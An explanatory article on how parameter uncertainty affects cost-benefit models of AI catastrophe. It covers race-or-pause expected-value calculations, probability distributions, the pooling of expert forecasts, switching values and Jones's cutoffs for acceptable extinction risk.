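# Parameter uncertainty in cost-benefit models of AI catastrophe

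## What the models calculate and why one set of best guesses is not enough

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by putting their gains and losses into a common unit and adding them up. Applied to advanced artificial intelligence, it weighs faster economic growth and better medicine against the chance that the technology kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity. Economists and philosophers have published several models of this kind since 2023. Each consists of equations and the numbers that go into them, called parameters, such as the probability of catastrophe or the growth rate. Nobody has measured most of these numbers, but modellers usually enter a point estimate, or single best guess, for each and treat it as known. Parameter uncertainty is the doubt about those guesses, and an uncertainty analysis uses the equations to work out how that doubt affects the recommendation.

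The recommendation is either to race, which means developing advanced AI now, or to pause, which means delaying it to lower the risk. The people who build the technology are debating this choice. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

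### Two calculations from single numbers

*Guys I might be an e/acc*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where AI risk is a common topic, compares expected deaths with and without a ten-year pause. (An "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, wants AI developed as fast as possible.) An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance that 8 billion people die counts as 800 million expected deaths.

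The author assumes that 60 million people die each year, that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) is 40 years away, and that it ends death if it goes well. Without a pause, 2.4 billion people die before it arrives and a 10% risk of catastrophe adds 800 million expected deaths, for a total of 3.2 billion. With a pause, 3 billion people die over 50 years and a 5% risk adds 400 million, for a total of 3.4 billion. The pause results in 200 million more expected deaths, and the author weakly opposes it.

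By the same figures, a ten-year pause would break even if it cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points instead of 5, though the post does not state this. The delay loses 600 million lives, and each percentage point of risk removed saves 80 million. One reader remarked that the margin was only about 6% of the total, and the author agreed that small changes in the assumptions could make either option come out ahead. Another reader doubted the 40-year timeline, but it does not affect the result, because those 40 years appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel.

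Another forum calculation, written in defence of the campaign group PauseAI, gives the opposite answer. Its author puts the chance of a good outcome at 50% if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives by 2034, and at 70% if it arrives in 2100. A good outcome is worth 10²⁶ dollars, and the 66-year delay reduces that by 10²⁴ dollars, or 1%. The loss from a bad outcome, 10¹⁸ dollars, is too small to affect the comparison. The expected value is about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars for 2034 and 7 × 10²⁵ dollars for 2100. The author maintains that no reasonable choice of numbers would change the conclusion. On these figures, the delay would be justified if it raised the chance of a good outcome by roughly half a percentage point.

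The two authors reach different answers mainly because the e/acc calculation counts people alive today, while the PauseAI calculation counts an enormous future. They also disagree about probabilities, but swapping those changes neither answer. If the count of deaths uses the PauseAI figures, a 66-year delay leads to almost 4 billion deaths and a 20-point cut in risk saves 1.6 billion lives, so racing is still better. If the PauseAI calculation uses the e/acc author's probabilities, ten years of delay loses a small fraction of 1% of the future's value, so pausing is still much better.

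### What goes in and what comes out

Published models are built more carefully than these, but they use much the same inputs: the probability of catastrophe, the gains from AI, the value of a life, the discount rate and the effect of delay.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe that range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, given by the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance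 that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasts in an earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, as reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Because the 62% covers much smaller events, a cost-benefit model cannot use it as the probability of extinction.

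The gains from AI come as higher consumption and as longer lives. How much the consumption is worth depends on relative risk aversion, written γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the standard formula for utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a year with consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

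The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of zero. Jones sets it so that a year of life for an average American today is worth six times what the person consumes in that year. If today's consumption is 1, a tenfold rise lifts utility from 6 to 8.3 when γ is 1, but only to 6.9 when γ is 2, and no amount of wealth can then lift it above 7. A modeller who picks γ = 2 therefore assumes that unlimited wealth improves a year of life by at most a sixth. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because each extra year adds a whole year's utility.

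Economists measure the worth of a life with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to slightly lower their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk by one in 10,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes $10 million as the figure that American agencies use and divides it by average consumption of $56,000 a year, so a person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of current consumption. The unit is convenient because a loss of income and a risk of death can both be stated in it. The figure is higher than the number of years anyone has left to live because people value being alive far more than their last dollars of spending.

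Even this number, the best documented of all, is uncertain. In his 2023 paper, Jones put consumption at around $40,000 a year, so the same $10 million would equal 250 years of consumption.

Discounting gives less weight to what happens later. At 1% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 90% of the same benefit today. A person who dies in ten years also loses fewer years of life than one who dies now. In the 2025 paper, Jones accounts for both effects and values a life at risk ten years from now at roughly 120 years of consumption instead of 180.

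The effect of delay has the least evidence behind it. This effect includes both how far the risk would fall during a pause and what people would forgo in the meantime. Jones's 2023 model does not include a pause, although he notes that waiting until the risk can be lowered may be the best course.

The models calculate different quantities. Jones (2023) calculates the highest risk worth accepting, and Jones (2025) calculates the share of national income to spend on safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the best time to launch. The simplest output is the net gain from choosing one policy over another, which is positive if the first policy is better.

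### The race-or-pause example

A model with four inputs is enough to show how the methods work:

net gain from pausing = p × r × W − k

| Input | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability of catastrophe under a race | 3% |
| r | share of that risk that a pause removes | 20% |
| W | worth of a person's remaining life | 180 years of consumption |
| k | cost of the pause per person | 2 years of consumption |

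The product p × r is the fall in each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe, here 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying this by W gives the benefit of the pause, 1.08 years of consumption. Subtracting the cost leaves 1.08 − 2 = −0.92, so the recommendation is to race. In dollars, at Jones's 2025 figures, the added safety from a pause would be worth about $60,000 per person and would cost about $112,000.

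The value of p is close to the forecasting tournament's 3%, and W is Jones's value of 180. The values of r and k are illustrative and don't come from any survey or measurement. The parameter k includes all the losses from waiting, both delayed income and deaths that better medicine would have prevented. It depends implicitly on relative risk aversion, γ, because a person with a high γ loses little when great wealth arrives late.

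The e/acc post fits the same formula, with p at 10% and r at 50%. The 600 million deaths from delay are 7.5% of the world's population. If every death counts as the loss of an average life, that is 7.5% of 180, or 13.5 years of consumption. The net gain is 9 − 13.5 = −4.5 years. Both calculations favour racing, but for different reasons. The pause in the post is much more effective than the one in the example, but the loss it causes is nearly seven times as large.

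The formula gives no weight to future generations. It assumes that the catastrophe is immediate and kills everyone, which excludes smaller disasters and bad futures that people survive. It also assumes that a pause holds everywhere and never raises the risk, although a pause that only some countries observed might raise it. W leaves out economic growth, which would make lives more valuable by the time a catastrophe came. The formula also applies a value of life that economists derive from small risks to much larger ones. For a cut in risk of 10 percentage points, it implies that each person would give up 18 years of consumption, which many could not pay.

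### When the best guess is a median and when it is a mean

A "best guess" can mean either the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

Surveys of AI researchers show this pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the race-or-pause example, with the other inputs at their central values, the median gives a net gain of −0.2 and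 the mean gives +3.8. The same survey therefore supports a race or a pause, depending on whether the modeller uses the median or the mean.

The mean is the right summary of one person's uncertainty about p for calculating an expected value, because the benefit of a pause rises in proportion to p. It is less clear that the mean of 1,321 people's answers describes what any one person should believe, since a few respondents who misread the question or exaggerate can raise it a lot. The median is less affected by such answers, but it also ignores how high the high answers go, including those of people who may have good reasons for alarm.

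### Uncertainty about parameters, about the model and about values

Uncertainty about p, or about the cost of a pause, concerns facts within a given set of equations. A Monte Carlo simulation can represent it. The modeller replaces each point estimate with a probability distribution, samples one value from each to make a draw, runs the model, and repeats this many thousands of times. The output is a distribution of net gains instead of the single figure −0.92. Its quality depends on the input distributions, and choosing those is a separate task.

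The equations may also be wrong. A reader of the e/acc post asked what would happen if AI only halved mortality instead of ending it. Going ahead without a pause would then bring 300 million further deaths over the ten years, and the pause would come out 100 million lives ahead instead of 200 million behind, without a change to any of the numbers the author had listed. Simple mistakes can also change results. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause option to Jones's 2023 model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing, and the corrected code showed that a pause was optimal in some cases.

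Running the faulty code on a million draws would not have exposed the error, because the draws change the parameter values but not the equations. A modeller can include some of the uncertainty about the equations by writing several rival models, giving each a weight, and sampling among them. But the weights are also guesses, and any consideration missing from all the models gets a weight of zero.

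Doubt about values is different because better data would not settle it. The e/acc post gives great weight to people who exist and almost none to whether more people come to exist. One reader replied that if a trillion people were to live after the arrival of AI, a pause that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save a billion of them in expectation. Bostrom's recommendation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* depends on a person-affecting stance, which counts only effects on people who exist. In the forum discussion of the paper, he says that he would not endorse that stance all things considered.

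A computer can sample the weight on future people as easily as it samples p. The average over the draws would then mix different moral positions, and people disagree about whether such an average means anything. Jones avoided this problem in his 2025 simulation by fixing γ at 2, the discount factor at 0.99 a year and the weight on future generations at zero. He gave distributions to five other inputs, including the extinction risk and the value of life. Of the three fixed inputs, γ is the hardest to classify as a fact or a moral judgment. Economists can estimate it from how people behave towards risk, so it looks like a fact, but in these models it also determines how much a richer future is worth against a chance of having no future.

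## Putting probability distributions on the inputs

A probability distribution replaces a point estimate with a range of values and a weight for each. In the race-or-pause example, instead of entering 3% for p, the modeller might say that p probably lies between 0.5% and 18% and is more likely to be near the bottom of that range than the top. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the inputs and define each one exactly.
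2. Fix the lowest and highest values that each input can take.
3. Choose a shape, which determines how the weight spreads between those bounds.
4. State whose uncertainty the distribution represents.
5. Work out the mean that these choices imply, and revise them if it is not believable.

Definitions matter most for p. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Even a distribution fitted to those answers would be too high for the example, which concerns extinction.

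### Bounds and shape

Some bounds follow from logic, such as the limits of 0 and 1 on a probability. Others are judgements, and a strict one is a strong claim because no draw can fall outside it. For example, an upper bound of 2% on p gives no weight to the view that the risk is 5%. It is usually safer to treat the low and high values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves a tenth of the draws outside them.

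A distribution's shape can matter as much as its bounds. A uniform distribution gives equal weight to equal intervals, so p is as likely to lie between 0 and 1% as between 1% and 2%. A log-uniform distribution gives equal weight to equal ratios, so p is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%. The log-uniform suits an input whose order of magnitude is uncertain. With bounds a and b, its mean is (b − a) / ln(b/a) and its median is √(ab).

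| | Uniform, 0 to 2% | Log-uniform, 0.01% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of p | 1% | 0.38% |
| Median of p | 1% | 0.14% |
| Chance that p is above 1% | 50% | 13% |
| Chance that p is below 0.1% | 5% | 43% |

A modeller who knew only that the risk was no more than 2% could defend either the uniform or the log-uniform distribution. With the other inputs at their central values, the expected benefit of a pause is 0.36 years of consumption under the uniform and 0.14 under the log-uniform.

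The log-uniform distribution cannot start at zero, so the modeller has to pick a small number as the lower bound, and this choice affects the results. Lowering the bound from 0.01% to 0.0001% cuts the mean from 0.38% to 0.20% and the median from 0.14% to 0.014%. Under a uniform distribution, the same change would barely affect either figure.

A lognormal distribution is often more convenient because it has no sharp upper edge. The logarithm of the input follows the familiar bell curve, and two numbers define it: the median and the log standard deviation, σ, which measures the width. A modeller who has a 5th and a 95th percentile in mind can find both:

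median = √(low × high), σ = ln(high/low) / 3.29

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The last step of the procedure is necessary because the mean depends heavily on σ. The mean is 5% above the median when σ is 0.3, 83% above it when σ is 1.1, and more than seven times the median when σ is 2. Someone who picks a median of 3% and a σ of 2 may therefore have accepted a mean of about 20% without noticing.

### Flat beliefs about each step

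People who know nothing about a quantity often give every value the same weight. One difficulty is that a distribution that is flat on one scale is not flat on another, as the uniform and log-uniform distributions show. Another arises when the modeller builds p from several steps.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail. The layers are a technical plateau (scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful), a cultural plateau (humanity bans the research), alignment (the goals of powerful AI keep it from destroying humanity) and oversight (people detect and disable systems that have destructive goals). Each layer matters only if the ones before it have failed, so the model multiplies conditional probabilities:

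P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails, given T failed) × P(A fails, given T and C failed) × P(O fails, given T, C and A failed)

A person with no information might give each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing, which makes the probability of doom 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If they had applied the same reasoning to doom itself, they would have put it at 50%.

The same gap appears with whole distributions. If each layer's chance of failure is uniform between 0 and 1, and the four are independent, the probability of doom has a mean of 6.25% and a median of 2.5%. The chance that it exceeds 50% is only about 0.6%, so a modeller who claimed complete ignorance about every layer would be almost certain that doom is less likely than not.

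Grossi argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone who is indifferent. Some methods of oversight would use aligned AI, so they are useless once alignment has failed. If those methods account for half of oversight's chance of success, the chance that oversight works after alignment fails is 25% instead of 50%, and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. That is an increase of half, though Grossi calls it roughly a third. If a further share of oversight's chance of success depends on a research ban, which has also failed by this stage, the probability of doom becomes 10.4%.

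A defender of the original number could reply that the 50% for oversight was already conditional on alignment failing, so nothing more needs to be subtracted. The dispute is then about which proposition to be indifferent towards, which the principle of indifference does not settle. Grossi acknowledges that the principle is controversial.

Including layers that nobody has thought of changes the answer more, and in the opposite direction. One extra layer with a 50% chance of failing halves the probability of doom to 3.1%, and four such layers reduce it to 0.39%. A modeller who claims to know nothing could therefore arrive at any of these figures, from 0.39% to 10.4%. In the race-or-pause example, they give net gains from −1.9 to +1.8 years of consumption, so the way a modeller divides up the problem can determine the recommendation.

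Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for a number or a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that probability is not always the best tool. A modeller who uses layers can at least compare the resulting distribution with a direct estimate of p and try to explain any large difference. The layers may also fail together. Grossi's example is a ban that collapses after depriving safety research of funding, which leaves oversight weaker than if nobody had tried a ban.

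### Whose uncertainty the distribution represents

A distribution for p can describe one person's uncertainty about p or the spread of opinion among many people. A survey that asks each expert for a single number measures only the spread of opinion.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its forecasting questions about the progress and effects of AI, about half of the total variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. If the same held for an input to a cost-benefit model, a distribution fitted only to the experts' best guesses would have about half the variance it should, and its standard deviation would be about 30% too small. The split might be different for the probability of extinction, but leaving out the experts' own uncertainty would still make the range too narrow.

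A decision-maker needs a distribution that represents their own beliefs after hearing the experts. When the experts' answers conflict, the decision-maker has to decide how to combine, or pool, them into that distribution.

### Combining experts who disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an extreme and lasting collapse of the population or the economy. Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12%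 among the sceptics.

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%. Averaging probabilities this way is called linear pooling. The main alternative, logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 832. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%.

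With the other inputs at their central values, the net gain from pausing is +1.6 years of consumption at 10.1% and −1.4 at 1.7%, so the choice of pooling rule alone changes the recommendation. The choice would matter less for many everyday forecasts. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that for any two forecasts, both rules give answers on the same side of 50%, so either rule works for someone who only wants to know whether an event is more likely than not. But cost-benefit models of catastrophe often depend on whether a risk is 2% or 10%.

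One argument for the geometric mean is that it responds more to very low forecasts. If the sceptics had said 0.0012%, a hundred times less than they did, the arithmetic mean would still be 10.0%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this sensitivity may explain why logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasting data. The theoretical argument is that logarithmic pooling averages the experts' evidence. An expert's log odds can be read as their total evidence for an event, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) shows that logarithmic pooling averages these totals. Logarithmic pooling also gives the same answer whether experts update on new data before or after their views are pooled, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow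 Analysis* (2022) explains that linear pooling does not.

An advantage of the arithmetic mean is that the averaged probabilities still add up to 100%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds assigns about 32.5% to every event, for a total of about 97%.

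The error can be much larger for catastrophes. Suppose the concerned group's 20% consists of 19% for loss of control and 1% for misuse, while the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10%. Pooling the totals geometrically gives 1.7%, but pooling each cause and then adding gives 1.0%. The arithmetic mean is 10.1% either way. One reader of the post proposed rescaling the pooled numbers so that they sum to 100%, but the probability of an event would then depend on which other events the experts had been asked about. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, no pooling formula both makes the parts add up to the total and gives the same answer whether the estimates are pooled before or after updating on new data.

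Tammet and colleagues ask when each rule would be exactly right. Averaging probabilities is right when one of several accounts of the world is true and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is right when, for instance, both experts are so overconfident that their log odds are twice what their evidence justifies. Neither is right when the experts have independent evidence. If two people start at 50% and each makes a separate discovery that lowers their estimate to 25%, the combined probability is 10%, lower than either estimate.

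The institute's participants read and discussed much of the same material, so multiplying their evidence together would count it twice. Missing information does not explain much of their disagreement. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and the answer to one of the best forecasting questions they found for narrowing the gap, due by 2030, would be expected to close only about 5% of it. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These views are closer to rival accounts of the world than to two measurements of the same quantity, which favours averaging the probabilities.

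An expected-value calculation also supports using the arithmetic mean, because the benefit of a pause is proportional to p. The net gain is +5.2 if the concerned group is right and −1.96 if the sceptics are. With equal weights the average is +1.6, which equals the net gain at the arithmetic mean. A simulation that draws 20% half the time and 0.12% the other half therefore uses the arithmetic mean, even if the modeller hasn't considered how to pool the estimates.

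*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, generates many synthetic forecasts and reports their geometric mean, about 1.6%, as its headline risk. The simple mean is higher. A reader objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across possible worlds. For a cost-benefit model the objection is correct, because each world contributes to the expected loss in proportion to its own risk.

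The arithmetic mean still requires weights, and equal weights are hard to justify here. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their sizes aren't evidence of how common each view is or how likely it is to be right. A modeller who gave the sceptics 90% of the weight because of their forecasting record would get a p of 2.1%, close to the geometric mean. Weights also deal with the best counterexample to averaging, which came from a reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds*. In it, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket seem worth buying, but only because the tenth person gets the same weight as each of the others.

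Someone who trusts the forecasting record of logarithmic pooling could also adopt 1.7% as their own probability and enter it in the model. The calculation would be valid because it depends only on the mean of the decision-maker's beliefs. But that record comes from questions whose answers are now known, which cannot include human extinction.

### Distributions for the race-or-pause example

The race-or-pause example uses a lognormal distribution for each input, with the earlier central values as medians.

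| Input | Median | Log standard deviation | Mean | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, probability of catastrophe | 3% | 1.1 | 5.5% | 0.5% to 18% |
| r, share of risk removed | 20% | 0.6 | 24% | 7.5% to 54% |
| W, worth of remaining life | 180 years | 0.3 | 188 years | 110 to 295 years |
| k, cost of the pause | 2 years | 0.5 | 2.27 years | 0.9 to 4.6 years |

The widths are illustrative and represent an imaginary modeller's beliefs. The range for W includes the 120 years that Jones gives for a life at risk a decade from now and the 250 years that follow from his older consumption figure. The range for k suits a short pause, so the 13.5 years of consumption implied by the e/acc post's ten-year delay would come up in fewer than one draw in 10,000.

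The distribution for p leans towards the concerned side of the debate. About 4% of draws exceed the concerned group's 20%, but fewer than 0.2% fall below the sceptics' 0.12%. Widening the distribution while holding the median at 3% would include more of the sceptics' view, but it would also raise the mean, because the high draws rise by more percentage points than the low draws fall. A modeller who treats 3% as the mean rather than the median would have to lower the median to 1.6%. For now, each draw samples the four inputs independently, and value judgements, such as the zero weight on future generations, stay fixed.

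A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but p and r cannot exceed 1. Without a cap, p would exceed 1 in about 7 draws in 10,000, and r in about 4 in 1,000. Setting those draws to exactly 1 lowers the mean of p from 5.49% to 5.46% and the mean of r from 23.94% to 23.86%, so the cap changes little here. It would matter more for a wider distribution. If p had a log standard deviation of 1.5, the cap would lower its mean from 9.2% to 8.4%. A beta distribution stays between 0 and 1, so it would need no cap. Its mean is easy to calculate by hand, but its median and other percentiles usually have no simple formula.

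## Changing one input at a time and finding where the recommendation flips

Once each input has a distribution, the modeller can find out how much each one affects the answer. The quickest way is to hold three of the four inputs at their medians, move the remaining one from its 5th percentile to its 95th, and record how far the net gain from pausing moves. Repeating this for every input gives the data for a tornado chart, a bar chart with the longest bar at the top and the shortest at the bottom.

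| Input | Low value | High value | Net gain at low value | Net gain at high value | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, probability of catastrophe | 0.49% | 18.3% | −1.82 | +4.60 | 6.4 |
| k, cost of the pause | 0.88 years | 4.55 years | +0.20 | −3.47 | 3.7 |
| r, share of risk removed | 7.5% | 53.7% | −1.60 | +0.90 | 2.5 |
| W, worth of remaining life | 110 years | 295 years | −1.34 | −0.23 | 1.1 |

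All the bars start from the central result of −0.92. The bars for p, k and r cross zero, so changing any one of these inputs alone can change the recommendation from race to pause. Changing W alone cannot, at least within its range. Even if a person's remaining life is worth 295 years of consumption, racing is still slightly better.

The bar for p is lopsided. Its high value adds 5.5 years to the net gain, but its low value subtracts only 0.9. Lowering p can at most eliminate the 1.08-year benefit, which leaves only the loss from the pause.

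The order of the bars depends on the ranges as much as on the equations. If the imaginary modeller instead varies every input by 10% in each direction, k comes first with a swing of 0.4, and p, r and W tie at about 0.2 because all three multiply the same benefit. So p tops the table because the modeller is so unsure about it. A chart with equal percentage changes shows how sensitive the result is to each input, but not how uncertain each input is.

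### Switching values

A switching value is the value of an input at which the recommendation changes while the other inputs stay fixed. In the race-or-pause example, the net gain is zero when p × r × W = k, so solving this equation for an input gives its switching value. For p, it is k / (r × W) = 2 / (0.2 × 180), or 5.6%.

| Input | Central value | Pause is better if the input is | Chance of this under its distribution |
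|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3% | above 5.6% | 29% |
| r | 20% | above 37% | 15% |
| k | 2 years | below 1.08 years | 11% |
| W | 180 years | above 333 years | 2% |

At the central values, the cost of the pause is 1.85 times its benefit. Each switching value is therefore 1.85 times the central value or, for k, the central value divided by 1.85. Whether such a change is plausible depends on the input. W would have to reflect a value of a statistical life of almost $19 million instead of $10 million. p would have to be just above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is far below the survey's 16.2% mean.

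The last column ranks the inputs differently from the tornado chart. The bar for k is longer than the bar for r, but most of it lies where racing is already the better policy, and making a pause even more expensive does not change the recommendation. An error in r is therefore more likely to lead to the wrong choice than an error in k.

Switching values are useful when people cannot agree on an input's distribution, because they may still agree on whether the input is above or below its switching value. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration don't agree on this for p, because the concerned group's 20% is above the switching value of 5.6% and the sceptics' 0.12% is below it.

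### Two inputs at once

The same algebra works for pairs of inputs. With W at 180, a pause that costs 2 years of consumption is worthwhile if p × r is more than 2/180, or 1.11%. The table gives the smallest r that justifies a pause for different values of p and k.

| p | k = 1 year | k = 2 years | k = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | none | none |
| 3% | 19% | 37% | 74% |
| 5% | 11% | 22% | 44% |
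| 10% | 5.6% | 11% | 22% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11% |

On a graph of p and r, each column is a curve separating the region where racing is better from the region where pausing is better. The curve is usually called a switching line because it is straight when both axes are logarithmic.

The line shows that if p is below 1.1%, a pause that costs 2 years cannot be worthwhile even if it removes all the risk, so the sceptics don't need to estimate r. At their estimate of 0.12%, a pause that removed all the risk would be worth only about 11 weeks of consumption. At the concerned group's estimate of 20%, the 2-year pause only has to remove a little over a twentieth of the risk. Debating how well a pause would work is therefore unlikely to settle anything between the two groups until they narrow their disagreement about p.

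### Break-even analysis in government

Government guidance recommends the same calculation for effects that are hard to measure. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the American guidance on analysing regulations, calls it threshold or break-even analysis. The analyst works out how small an unquantified benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The UK Treasury's Green Book uses the term switching value. Under the 2003 circular, a break-even figure isn't enough for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, which also need a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. A pause in AI development would be far above that threshold.

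Break-even analysis is most tempting when nobody knows how well a policy works, but it is informative only if people have some idea whether the true effect is above or below the break-even figure. Suppose the American government spends $1 billion on AI safety and counts only the lives of its 340 million residents, at $10 million each. The spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. Although that reduction is small, no evidence could distinguish a programme that achieves it from one that has no effect, or from one that raises the risk slightly by speeding up AI research.

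### Jones's cutoff for existential risk

The main results of Jones's 2023 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, are switching values for the probability of extinction. In the fuller of its two models, society either adopts advanced AI or rejects it for good. Adoption raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. If U₀ is social welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare with AI when all goes well, adoption is better as long as (1 − risk) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The cutoff is therefore:

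highest acceptable risk = 1 − U₀ / U₁

If AI would make the future worth 25% more, for example, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%.

Welfare here is the discounted sum of everyone's utility over time. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ above 1, the formula per person is:

U = ū / D − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (D + (γ − 1) × g)]

where g is the growth rate and D is the discount rate plus the death rate, minus the birth rate. Jones sets D at 2%, of which 1 percentage point is the death rate. When γ is 2, ū has to be 7 for a year of life today to be worth six times consumption. The first term is then 7/0.02 = 350, which is what welfare would be if everyone were infinitely rich from the start. The second term is the shortfall from not being infinitely rich. Without AI, it is 1/0.04 = 25, so welfare is 325. With AI, it is 1/0.12 = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

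The paper reports cutoffs for three values of γ, for ordinary and infinite growth, and with and without a halving of the death rate:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Changing γ alone moves the cutoff for 10% growth from 35% to 1.9%, and most of the fall happens before γ reaches 2. At 1.5, which the paper does not report, the formula gives a cutoff of 10%. Reversing the calculation gives a switching value for γ. If the risk is 3%, adoption is better when γ is below about 2.45 and worse when it is above. Two economists who agreed on everything else would therefore give opposite advice if one used a γ of 2 and the other used 3, both ordinary textbook values.

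Lower mortality matters much more than greater wealth once γ is 2 or more, because a high γ limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years. At γ = 2, lowering the death rate by about 11%, which would extend life expectancy from 100 years to 112, raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 10%. Infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. A model that leaves medical improvements out of the benefits therefore omits the input most likely to change the recommendation.

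### The one-in-three gamble

The paper's best-known number comes from its simpler model, where the choice is how long to use the AI. Each year of use adds 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as growth divided by risk, here 10, exceeds the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of consumption. That multiple starts at 6 and rises as people get richer.

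Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), this value rises slowly and reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. When γ is 2, the value reaches 10 after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it takes 2.4 years and the risk is 2%. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, Jones called the willingness to take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone surprising.

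If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5. This is below 6, the starting value of a year of life, so the AI should never be used. Jones reports both cases and describes the result under logarithmic utility as very sensitive to the risk. The switching value for the risk is 10%/6, or 1.67% a year. It is the same for every γ because the value of a year of life always starts at 6.

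The total risk worth taking also rises, unexpectedly, as the yearly risk falls. Under logarithmic utility, it is 33% when the yearly risk is 1%, but 50% when the yearly risk is 0.5%, because a safer AI is worth using for longer, in this case 140 years. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. A reader who saw only the 50% figure might wrongly conclude that the modeller had assumed a more dangerous technology.

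These numbers are for a person with average American consumption. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, and in the model a year of their lives is worth a smaller multiple of their consumption. With γ at 2, the switching value is 4% a year for someone who consumes half the American average and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average. At a risk of 2% a year, the first person would want the AI and the second would not, even though they agree on every fact and have the same attitude to risk. Jones makes the general point that rich people should be less willing to take the gamble.

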